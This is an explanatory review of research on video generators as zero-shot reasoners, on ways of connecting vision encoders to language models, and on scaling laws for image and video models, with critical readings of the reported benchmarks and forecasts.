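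There is less public evidence on how compute affects large video systems. OpenAI generated clips from the same inputs and starting noise at several points in Sora's training, and reported that quality "improves markedly" with compute. It published samples but no measurements of quality, and withheld the details of the model. It also listed failures, such as glass that doesn't shatter properly and objects that appear from nowhere.

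The quality of generated video has kept rising. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a generator that makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with sound. In April 2026 it led Google's Veo 3.1 by 79 points on Arena, where users vote between two anonymous clips. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 61% of the votes. In ByteDance's own tests, the average rating for motion rose from 2.39 out of 5 for the previous version to 3.75, while the share of clips rated 4 or higher rose from 1% to 67%. The improvement looks much more sudden on the second measure, though both are based on the same ratings. ByteDance changed the architecture and added new kinds of input at the same time, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from compute.

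### Can a video generator do other vision tasks?

Language models took over many specialised tasks once users could describe a task in a prompt. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, argue that video models are on the same path. The Google DeepMind team gave Google's Veo 3 an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and the system produced an eight-second video. "Zero-shot" means the model received no examples of the task and no extra training for it. To test whether Veo 3 could find edges, for instance, the team prompted it to turn all edges into black outlines while the objects faded away.

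The study covered 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks, the researchers generated twelve videos each and judged what fraction solved the task. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, and a rate near one as a sign of reliability. Another seven tasks had numerical scores. The table shows some results for the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
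| Edge detection, score out of 1 | 0.77 | 0.90, specialised model |
| Outlining 1 to 3 large objects, overlap out of 1 | 0.74 | 0.73, Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Separating and lining up animals, correct number | 93% | About chance, Veo 2 |
| Solving a 5 by 5 maze | 78% | 14%, Veo 2 |

The jump on mazes is striking because Veo 2 and Veo 3 came out only about half a year apart. But a model that solved any given maze only 14% of the time would also succeed at least once in ten tries 78% of the time, if the tries were independent. Users who couldn't check answers automatically would have to find the successful attempt themselves. The score for object outlines also comes from the best frame of the video, which a user can't identify in advance. Wiedemer and colleagues also report scores for the last frame, but note that these may be too low because Veo often keeps animating a scene after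 finishing the task. Prompt wording also affected scores, with a gap of 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts on one set of symmetry puzzles.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical about the same model, Veo 3, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Five specialists selected problems, mostly from existing tests, in 12 categories including geometry, physics, counting and charts. The researchers generated six videos for each problem, graded them as good, moderate or bad, and counted the successes. Veo 3 could find a conspicuous object and follow a short path with few branches. It almost always failed on long paths with many branches, and when it folded or moved geometric shapes, they often passed through themselves. The study suggests that Veo 3 tends to produce what looks plausible rather than what is spatially correct, and concludes that video models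 are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues mainly asked whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, while Guo and colleagues asked whether it could do harder tasks dependably. Both sets of hand-judged problems are too small to give precise success rates. For forecasting, occasional success can be a useful early sign that an ability is emerging, but it doesn't show how long the ability will take to become dependable.

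Over the following year, video models gained the ability to take several images and clips as input. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, used this to test whether a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. They tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. One task recoloured pictures by a rule they had made up, to make sure that the models had not met it in training:

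new red = 255 − blue; new green = green; new blue = (red + 128) mod 256

The rule changes a pixel with the values (200, 50, 30) to (225, 50, 72). The prompt explained this rule in words, but without examples Omni's error was about as large as if it had returned the picture unchanged. For still images, one example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt arrangements, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them.

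However, showing the model a finished picture without the original helped almost as much as showing it a full before-and-after pair. A finished picture alone reveals little about the rule, so much of the gain probably came from showing the model what the result should look like.

Results on more familiar tasks fit this reading. Examples greatly reduced errors in marking the direction of surfaces, tracking body joints and outlining a chosen object in a video, where much of the difficulty lies in specifying the output. They helped less consistently with reasoning. On 50 reasoning tasks, five examples made so little difference that the error ranges with and without them overlapped. But in a simulation of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, both models improved with examples even though the prompt already stated the rules exactly, which counts against this reading. Additional examples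 sometimes made results worse, apparently because the models mixed up scenes from different examples.

Specialised models still do better on the perception tasks and are much cheaper. Hochlehnert and colleagues list a price of $9.64 per minute of video for Omni 1.1, so ten eight-second attempts cost about $13. Even if video models become general, it may be some time before they replace dedicated systems for work such as measuring depth.

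### Reasoning or plausible continuation

A video of a red circle moving through a maze looks the same whether the model worked out the route or produced a typical motion that happened to fit. Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of such a video to the steps a language model writes out, and call the process "chain-of-frames". The comparison is doubtful for a model that removes noise from all frames at once, because the model need not determine the route in the order the frames are shown.

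Several kinds of tests could help distinguish a video model that reasons from one that only produces a plausible continuation. One uses pairs of problems that look almost alike but have different answers, such as two mazes that differ by one wall. A model that works out the route should change it when the wall moves, while one that imitates typical motion would often draw the same path. Problems with unfamiliar rules also help, because the training videos don't show what usually happens under those rules. Researchers also need to check that the answer didn't come from another part of the system.

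That last possibility is a serious concern because many generators include a language model that rewrites the user's prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues accept that Veo 3's solutions to Sudoku puzzles probably came from such a rewriter. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the image alone. A rewriter is therefore less likely to have solved those tasks, though it may still have given useful hints.

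*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the rewriter's role directly. The researchers printed questions on an image with an empty answer box and asked generators to complete the task shown. The questions ranged from copying a word to arithmetic and general knowledge. They then repeated the test with a rewritten prompt, and again with only the answer deleted from that prompt.

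| Generator | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the first column overstate how badly the image models reason, because the models failed even to copy a visible word and may not have understood the task. After further training, four image models copied words correctly 80% to 93% of the time but answered at most 2% of the arithmetic and knowledge questions, even those they had trained on. In these models, then, a language model does the symbolic reasoning and the generator draws the result. This division of work may not hold for mazes, where the route is hard to put into words. Closed systems such as GPT-Image-2.5 answered up to 98% of the questions, but Chu and colleagues could not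 switch off the systems' rewriters to find out why.

To test whether pixels themselves were the obstacle, Chu and colleagues also trained flow-matching transformers that work directly on pixels and have no text component. The models have 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, and a typical canvas of 192 by 192 pixels gives 576 patches. The problem appears on the canvas as printed characters, sometimes with curves, regions or a maze. The model draws a new frame that adds one step of the working, takes that frame as its next input, and repeats this until it writes an answer. Each step has to build on what earlier frames contain, because the canvas is the model's only memory.

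The main measure is the error per step, which is the share of next frames with at least one wrong character when the model starts from a correct canvas. For drawings, a frame counts as wrong if the overlap between the changed pixels and the correct change is below 0.8. On text tasks, the error fell from 0.174 for the smallest model to 0.037 for the largest. A curve fitted to the models with up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's error to within 2%.

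A steady fall in this error can produce a sudden rise in solved problems. If a problem takes ten steps and errors are independent, a model with an error of 0.174 per step gets 15% of answers correct, and one with an error of 0.037 gets 69%. On word problems, accuracy rose from 3.7% with 7.6 million parameters to 78.6% with 130 million. A forecaster who tracked only final answers would have had little reason to expect this rise from the smallest model's results, so error per step is the better early measure when it is available.

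Models that drew the final answer directly, without intermediate frames, stayed near 1% on word problems at every model size. On a task that required calculating a result and then painting the matching region, the 130-million-parameter model solved 98.1% of new problems when trained to work step by step and 29.2% when trained to answer directly. Training the direct version four times as long raised its score only to 31.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the step-by-step models, which saw correct intermediate steps during training and use more computation per problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers then raised a 130-million-parameter model's accuracy on word problems from 23.7% to 84.6%. More supervised training with the same compute reached at most 39.0%, so the model gained more from its own attempts than from further examples of correct steps.

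These experiments show that a network can calculate by drawing, at least on small synthetic problems like those it was trained on. They don't show that training on ordinary video produces this ability, and the failures of existing generators suggest that it often doesn't. A maze-solving system such as Veo 3 is an intermediate case. A useful test would be to move a wall partway through a generated solution, have the model continue from the altered frame, and check whether it finds the new route.

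## Connecting vision to a language model

Most systems that answer questions about pictures use a language model to write the answer. They differ in how the picture reaches the language model, which parts are trained on images, and where visual detail gets lost. To compare them, suppose a user supplies a 672-by-672-pixel photograph of a bus and asks where the bus is going. The answer is on the destination sign, which has eight letters and measures 168 by 42 pixels.

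### Late fusion

Late fusion joins a vision encoder and a language model that have each had their own training. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, call this the dominant approach. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, set the pattern. It shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and a CLIP encoder turns the 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, into 256 vectors. A small network called a projector converts each vector v to the length of the language model's word embeddings. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single learned matrix:

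h = Wv

The language model receives h₁ to h₂₅₆ along with the tokens of the question, and predicts the answer the same way it continues any other text.

LLaVA's vision encoder stayed frozen throughout training. The first stage trained only the projector, on about 600,000 captioned images. The second stage trained the projector and the language model together, on about 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Both stages used very little data compared with what the encoder and language model had already learned from.

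Shrinking the photograph causes the first loss of detail. The sign is now 56 by 14 pixels and covers about four patches, with two letters in each. The encoder also runs without the question, so it can't prioritize the sign. Its training objective matters too, since CLIP-style features miss fine visual detail (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026). Encoders that accept larger images avoid some of the shrinking but produce more tokens, which models such as Qwen3-VL then merge.

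Developers disagree about whether to freeze the encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open-weight models whose encoders stay frozen during pretraining. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a model whose encoder comes from Qwen2.5-VL and is trained throughout to learn Korean visual content. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls the evidence from earlier comparisons mixed, but finds that further training of Gemma 4's encoder greatly improved a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors.

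### Cross-attention

Flamingo, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, kept image tokens out of the text sequence. A frozen encoder processes the bus photograph, and a small transformer condenses the result into 64 vectors. Flamingo then inserts new layers between those of the language model. In these layers, each text token draws on the image vectors:

y ← y + tanh(g) · attention(queries from y; keys and values from the image)

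The learned number g starts at zero, so at first the new layers add nothing and the language model works exactly as before. As training moves g away from zero, each inserted layer can add visual information to the question's tokens.

Training changes only the condensing network and the new layers, which protects the language model's skill with text. The additions are still large, at about 10 billion parameters in the biggest Flamingo, whose frozen language model has 70 billion. Detail is most likely to be lost when the condensing network reduces its input to 64 vectors. If those vectors don't preserve the letters on the sign, later layers can't recover them.

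### Early fusion

Early fusion trains one transformer on text and images from the start. Meta's Chameleon (2024) resizes the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, and an image tokeniser replaces it with 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192. The codes and the words share one vocabulary, so the transformer processes the codes for the bus and the words of the question in the same way. The tokeniser is trained separately and then frozen. The transformer starts from random weights rather than from an existing language model, so its training compute has to cover learning language as well as vision.

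Each code carries 13 bits. The tokeniser reduces the sign, now 128 by 32 pixels, to about 16 codes, or 208 bits, and a tokeniser trained to reproduce the general look of an image may not use those bits to preserve letters. Chameleon did read poorly, and *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 1.5% for Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter version on questions about scanned documents. But it lists 76.3% for Emu3, which also turns images into codes, so this kind of compression does not rule out reading.

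Transfusion, another design from 2024, keeps image latents as continuous numbers and trains the transformer on two losses. Tong and colleagues used this method for the joint training runs described earlier, with the combined loss

L = L_text + 3 · L_flow

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word and L_flow is the flow-matching loss used by image generators. Each word draws only on what comes before it, while the patches of one image all draw on one another. The same network can answer the question about the bus in words or draw a new bus in 25 denoising steps.

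Some early-fusion models still use a vision encoder. Tong and colleagues took their image vectors from a frozen SigLIP 2 by default. It worked better than the compression networks normally used for image generation, both for answering questions and for generating images. Raw pixels came fairly close to SigLIP 2 at answering questions but produced worse images.

### Encoder-free models

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 replaces the 550-million-parameter vision encoder of the larger Gemma models with a 35-million-parameter projection, which turns each image patch into a token. It can process the bus photograph at full size, as 14 by 14 = 196 patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Position vectors based on each patch's coordinates encode its location in the image. Google trained the whole model from scratch.

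As in LLaVA, the sign covers about four patches, but with nine times as many pixels. The projection can still lose some detail, because it reduces each patch's 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers to a token of 3,840. The language model's early layers then have to do the work of an encoder.

An encoder-free model studied by Harwath and colleagues seems to have learned an encoder of its own in its early layers. They gave the model 797 photographs, each preceded by a matching caption, an unrelated caption or blank space. Through the first 12 of 48 layers, the image vectors were almost the same in all three cases, and only after that did they depend on the text. In a second test, the researchers ran images, sound and text separately through the early layers before combining them. Accuracy on questions that required all three was the same as when the model processed them together from the start. An encoder-free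 model could use a question to guide how it processes an image from the first layer, but this one doesn't seem to.

### Adding vision to an existing language model

Starting from a trained language model greatly reduces the multimodal data needed for training. In the NaViL experiments, a model with random starting weights needed over ten times as many captioned images as one built on an existing language model to reach a comparable loss. Tian and colleagues also gave image tokens their own attention and feed-forward weights inside the language model, and the resulting model reached the same loss with a tenth of the data.

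The finished model, NaViL-2B, needed far more images than LLaVA's short training did because its vision encoder started from scratch. The model first trained on 500 million captioned images while the original text weights stayed frozen. It then trained on another 185 million examples, including plain text, with the text attention weights also trainable. Only the last stage, which used 68 million examples, trained all the weights.

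The advantage of starting from a language model shrinks with longer training. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained from scratch with one that began from a language model trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but the paper estimates that it may need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images.

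Brown and colleagues measured how adding vision affects a language model's skill with text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text, then continued training on a mixture of 70% text and 30% captioned images, using about a third as much compute as in the first stage. In every design they tried, text scores stayed within a point of those of a control model trained only on text. But in other runs with a fixed number of captioned images, training on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run clearly lowered scores on questions about images.

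### How large the encoder should be

Many developers use the same vision encoder for language models of very different sizes. Tian and colleagues tested this practice by combining language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion. Enlarging the language model steadily lowered the loss on captions when the encoder was fixed at 600 million parameters. Enlarging the encoder helped less and less when the language model was fixed.

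The best encoder size here is the smallest for which doubling would change the loss by less than 1% of the loss with the 75-million-parameter encoder. On logarithmic scales, this size rose in a straight line with language model size. Larger language models can therefore make use of larger encoders, although a line based on three language models is weak support for extrapolation.

Current models differ widely in the size of the vision encoder relative to the language model. NaViL-2B pairs an encoder of 0.6 billion parameters with a language model of 1.8 billion, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has an encoder of only 0.55 billion. The two aren't directly comparable, because Gemma's encoder is trained separately while NaViL's is trained together with the language model.

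NaViL's benchmark results don't show that its approach is better than late fusion. It averaged 67.1 on seven general tests, against 67.0 for InternVL-2.5-2B, a late-fusion model that uses the same language model. Without MMVet, a test on which NaViL led by 17.5 points, NaViL would average 65.3 and InternVL-2.5-2B 68.0.

### Whether a separate encoder is worth keeping

Shukor and colleagues found little reason to keep the encoder. They trained 457 models from scratch, some with an encoder and some without, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. In both designs, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.049), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. The encoder-free models, which they call early fusion, did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model without an encoder averaged 47.6% on questions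 about images, compared with 46.8% for one with an encoder.

Brown and colleagues also trained everything from scratch but reached the opposite conclusion. They suspect that Shukor and colleagues trained the encoder with too low a learning rate. They also argue that averaging the loss over captions, plain text and mixed documents hid differences in vision performance. In their own tests, encoder-free models of every size needed about three times as much compute to match models with an encoder.

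The disadvantage did not come from having fewer parameters. These scores are for models with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and equal training compute:

| Where the extra 0.4 billion parameters go | Questions about images | Text and charts in images |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | 44.4% | 38.2% |
| Nowhere (encoder-free) | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| Wider language model, shared with text | 38.6% | 29.3% |
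| First 8 of 28 layers, image tokens only | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Last 8 layers, image tokens only | 35.1% | 23.3% |

Image tokens seem to need parameters of their own early in the network, but these can sit inside the language model. For the best placement, Brown and colleagues added a second feed-forward network ΔF to each of the first eight layers:

h′ = h + F(h) + m · ΔF(h)

F is the ordinary feed-forward network (both take a normalised copy of h), and m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text. The disadvantage of encoder-free models may depend on resolution, since the encoder-free model matched the encoder when a small four-layer network compressed 640-pixel images into the usual 256 tokens.

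Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, predict that the disadvantage will disappear with scale. They trained matched models with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder and fitted the loss on text that follows an image to the formula

L = E + K · C^(−γ)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. They assumed that E is the same for both designs. The exponent γ was 0.378 without an encoder and 0.300 with one, so ten times the compute removes 58% of the remaining loss in the first case and 50% in the second. At the largest budget, the encoder-free models still needed about 1.6 times as much compute for the same loss. The fitted curves cross at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80% interval of 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². If developers train each model on five times the compute-optimal amount of data, to get a smaller model that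 is cheaper to run, the crossing moves to 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

| Study | Active parameters, excluding any encoder | Training compute, FLOPs | Result without an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.3 to 4 billion | Up to about 10²² | About equal loss |
| Brown and colleagues | 0.6 to 6.4 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.9 × 10²² in the main comparisons | About 3 times the compute needed |
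| Chen and colleagues | 0.07 to 2.4 billion | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Behind, but predicted to catch up near 10²² |

The upper limit for Shukor and colleagues is an estimate from their largest models and datasets.

Brown and colleagues' largest budget is well above both predicted crossing points, yet their encoder-free models still trailed the encoder-based ones. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Chen and colleagues kept the encoder at about 400 million parameters while the language model grew. If the best encoder size grows with the language model, as the NaViL results suggest, this increasingly held back their encoder-based models. Brown and colleagues enlarged the encoder in proportion to the language model, and the gap did not close. Chen and colleagues also used language models with many experts, and image tokens were concentrated more heavily in some experts when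 there was no encoder. Such models may be able to set aside capacity for vision on their own.

When encoder-free models catch up also depends on what the loss measures. In Chen and colleagues' projections, they catch up first on science problems, then on charts, and much later on captions, screenshots and printed text. They can therefore catch up on average while still struggling with text such as the bus sign. On questions about scanned documents, an encoder-free model with 2.2 billion active parameters scored 57.0%, while its counterpart with an encoder scored 68.9%.

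Forecasts based on early results from an encoder-free run can also be too pessimistic. In one such run, loss on image data fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention going to image tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.65 during the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model ignores image tokens until they become useful, and that their representations improve little until then.

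Even if Brown and colleagues are right, the choice of design should have a limited effect on when visual abilities arrive. If compute grows tenfold every two years, as assumed earlier, an encoder-free model that needs three times as much compute would arrive about one year later.

### What current models use

Recent models use several of these designs:

| Model | How images enter | Training of the visual part |
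|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3 and 4.5 billion | Encoder, 150 million parameters | Frozen during pretraining |
| Gemma 4, 26 and 31 billion | Encoder, 550 million parameters | Frozen during pretraining |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 48-pixel patches, one projection | From scratch with the language model |
| Inkling-Small | 40-pixel patches, four-layer network | With the language model |
| Kimi K3 | Encoder | From scratch with the language model |
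| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Encoder and linear projector | Pretrained, then trained further |

The details for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, come from Brown and colleagues. Most of the models in the table have open weights, and the leading closed models may work differently.

There is no clear move away from encoders. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small on 30 July 2026, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, went back to an encoder, with 292 million parameters, according to Brown and colleagues.

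Gemma 4 shows that a model without an encoder can still do well at reading. The 12-billion-parameter version, which has no encoder, scored 88.4% on questions about infographics, close to the 89.3% of the 26-billion-parameter version, which has one. Google did not release a 12-billion-parameter version with an encoder, so these scores can't show whether removing the encoder raised or lowered performance.

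## Scaling laws for images and video

The comparisons of models with and without an encoder relied on curves fitted to small training runs. Forecasters use the same kind of curve to estimate the loss of untrained models. For images and video, these estimates have been fairly accurate up to about ten times beyond the scale tested. Some published forecasts reach thousands of times further. Even a correct forecast of the loss may not show what the model will be able to do.

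### One formula for many kinds of data

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested at OpenAI whether the scaling laws found for text also hold for other kinds of data. They trained autoregressive transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, and fitted the loss in each case to

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

where C is training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The other term is the reducible loss. Its exponent α sets how fast it shrinks, and C₀ is a constant fitted to each kind of data. If a large enough transformer could learn the data perfectly, L∞ would measure the randomness in the data itself, and the reducible loss would measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

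The images came from about 100 million web photographs, shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side. Each colour value was a token, so a 32-by-32 image had 3,072 tokens. For larger images and for video, an image tokeniser first replaced the pixels with codes. The video data was only about 100 hours, in 16-frame clips.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute:

| Data | Tokens per example | α | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
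|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.10 | About 1,000 times |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as codes | 1,024 | 0.12 | About 320 times |
| Video, 64 × 64 pixels, as codes | 4,096 | 0.14 | About 140 times |

These multiples are very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent printed as 0.10 could be anything from 0.095 to 0.105, which puts the compute multiple for 32-pixel images between about 740 and 1,470.

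For language, Henighan and colleagues list an exponent of 0.048, which isn't comparable with the others because the language formula has no irreducible term. Even with the largest language models of the time, there was no usable estimate of that term. By the formula as listed, halving the loss would take almost two million times the compute.

For 32-pixel images, the fitted loss at one petaflop-day of compute (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs) is 2.21 + 0.143 = 2.353, where 2.21 is the irreducible loss. A hundred times as much compute lowers the total to 2.21 + 0.090 = 2.300. The reducible loss falls by 37%, but the total falls by only 2%. Fitting these totals without an irreducible term would give an exponent of about 0.005 instead of 0.10. The language exponent was fitted without that term, so we can't tell from it whether text improves faster or slower than images.

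The formula also gives the compute needed for a nearly perfect model, one whose reducible loss is a single nat (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for a whole image. This is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs for 8×8-pixel images and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ for 32×32-pixel images, and the second figure is far beyond any conceivable training run. No practical task needs a model this good. It would be more useful to know how much the reducible loss must fall before a particular skill appears, but the formula can't be used to predict that.

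### Recognition levels off at both ends

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, fitted error rates instead of losses. They trained ViTs with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion labelled images. The lowest error for a given amount of compute followed

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

This is close to a plain power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The constant d flattens the curve at the low end, because even a model that always guesses the most common class is sometimes right. At the high end, the error approaches c instead of zero.

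The largest model, ViT-G, had nearly 2 billion parameters and scored 90.45% on ImageNet, then a record. Accuracy continued to level off after that. *Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) mentions a later model with 4 billion parameters that reached 90.9%. On a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, ViT-G scored 90.81%, barely above the 90.72% of an earlier ViT, and Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that the test was nearly exhausted. On the harder ObjectNet, ViT-G scored only 70.5%, two points below CLIP. The constant c therefore indicates when a benchmark stops being informative, and vision can still improve a great deal after that.

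Larger models also learned more from each image. To reach the same error as ViT-Large, the smallest ViT needed nearly 100 times as many pretraining images with ten labelled examples per class, and about 20 times as many with full fine-tuning. But large models had this advantage only when they trained on enough different images. ViT-Large's error stopped falling at 27% with a dataset of 30 million images and reached 19% with a larger one, while the smallest model gained nothing from the larger dataset.

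Parameter count is an incomplete measure of model size, since two networks with equally many parameters can differ in depth and width. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted the error for one dimension x at a time, such as depth, with t for compute:

E = αx^(−a) + (βx^b + ξ)t^(−c) + ε

Increasing x lowers the first term but raises the second, because a larger model can process fewer images with the same compute. The best value of x therefore grows as t^(c/(a + b)). The fitted exponents were 0.45 for depth, 0.22 for width and 0.6 for the size of the feed-forward network. With ten times the compute, the best depth, width and feed-forward size, each considered separately, are 2.8, 1.7 and 4 times as large.

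This method needed 115 training runs. It produced SoViT-400m, which matched ViT-g's performance with the same pretraining compute, but had 40% of the parameters and took less than half the compute to run. Among small models, the best shape for classification was not the best for captioning, though this difference mostly disappeared in large models.

### Larger models or more data

A developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against training data. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7, where C is training compute, for every kind of data they tested, with exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. Since C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the amount of data would then grow only as C^0.3. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model five times as large on twice as many tokens. If this were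 right, a shortage of images or video would rarely hold back progress.

The 2020 results already showed that the fitted trends could not all continue. The loss predicted from compute eventually fell below the lowest loss possible with the amount of data that the same rule prescribed. Changing the exponent for model size by just 5% greatly shifted the point where the two curves crossed.

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the high exponent to the earlier study's use of losses from the middle of long training runs as the results for shorter runs. Training usually lowers the learning rate toward the end, which reduces the loss, so a model halfway through a long run does worse than one whose training was planned to end there. As a result, the earlier study overestimated the benefit of larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the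 same problem for text in 2022 and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

Recent image and video studies mostly agree with the correction. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, a study from Adobe, fitted the loss of diffusion models to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is for too little data. Replacing D with C/6N and minimising the loss gives a best model size that grows as C^(b/(a + b)). This exponent is 0.52 for images, where a is 0.315 and b is 0.336, and 0.54 for video, where they are 0.330 and 0.394. Ge and colleagues suggest that a video model needs more capacity because it has to track objects and camera movement as well as appearance. The difference between the exponents is uncertain, since the 80% interval for video runs from 0.47 to 0.80.

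*Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied text-to-image diffusion transformers trained at Luma AI with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. It also found an even split, but at about 200 image tokens per parameter.

| Study | Data | Growth of best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | 32-pixel images | C^0.65 | – |
| Henighan and colleagues | Video codes | C^0.71 | – |
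| Yan and colleagues | 32-pixel images | C^0.55 | Over 400 |
| Chickering and colleagues | Image latents | C^0.50 | About 200 |
| Ge and colleagues | Image latents | C^0.48 to C^0.52 | – |
| Ge and colleagues | Video latents | C^0.53 to C^0.56 | – |

The exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters less in practice than the table suggests, at least for diffusion. Chickering and colleagues found that training on twice the optimal amount of data raised the loss by less than 0.5% compared with the best use of the same compute. Training on too little data raised the loss much more. The best ratio also rose with resolution, from 165 tokens per parameter at 256 pixels a side to 247 at 768 pixels. However, a larger image has many more tokens, so the number of images needed per parameter fell. High-resolution training is therefore more likely to be limited by compute than by the number of images available.

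### A forecast for predicting pixels

Yan and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, made an unusually explicit forecast of when a transformer could learn to see by predicting images one pixel at a time, with no patches, tokeniser or labels. Each pixel is a token, and the loss function is the same as in a text model.

At each of three resolutions, the study used five compute budgets and trained seven networks of different shapes at each budget, for 105 runs in all. For each budget, it fitted a parabola to the results and took the lowest point as the best model size. It also measured how well each model completed the bottom half of an image, and how accurately a probe on the model's features classified ImageNet images.

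For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for text. Yan and colleagues attribute this to how little meaning a single pixel carries. The word "cat" implies fur, whiskers and meowing, while one orange pixel could belong to a cat or a car.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters for images depends on the task, though, so "compute-optimal" means little unless the task is specified. Their projections for 64-pixel images and 10²⁴ FLOPs work out to about 25 tokens per parameter for the best classifier and about 430 for the best image completion. A model built for completion would need four times as many images as one built for classification.

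The largest budget in the 32-pixel experiments was 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where the best accuracy was 39.75%. The team then trained a model with five times as much compute to test the fitted curve, which predicted an accuracy of 46.39%. The model reached 46.41%. The prediction for image completion was nearly as close, with a Fréchet distance (a measure like FID) of 240 instead of the predicted 244.

From there, Yan and colleagues extrapolated to much larger budgets:

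| Image size | 10²² FLOPs | 10²³ FLOPs | 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 43.1% | 48.8% | 54.4% |
| 32 × 32 | 60.1% | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 62.7% | 73.8% | 84.9% |

The model behind the last figure would have 81 billion parameters and train on half a billion images. Since that many images are easy to find, Yan and colleagues conclude that compute is the bottleneck. Training compute for frontier models grows four to five times a year, so they expect modelling images pixel by pixel to become feasible within five years.

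The successful check gives only limited support to these projections. It covered a fivefold increase in compute at 32 pixels, while the projections extend to about 10,000 times the compute of the main experiments, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. The projections also add the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, 11.1 in the 64-pixel row. At that rate accuracy would pass 100% at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the line must eventually flatten, as Zhai and colleagues' curve does.

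A power law in the error rate is another reasonable curve, and it gives a much lower forecast. The two measured accuracies at 32 pixels, 39.75% and 46.41%, correspond to errors of 60.25% and 53.59%. Extending a power law through these two errors gives an accuracy of about 70% at 10²⁴ FLOPs, rather than 79%. A fivefold test can barely distinguish the two curves, because they separate clearly only at larger budgets.

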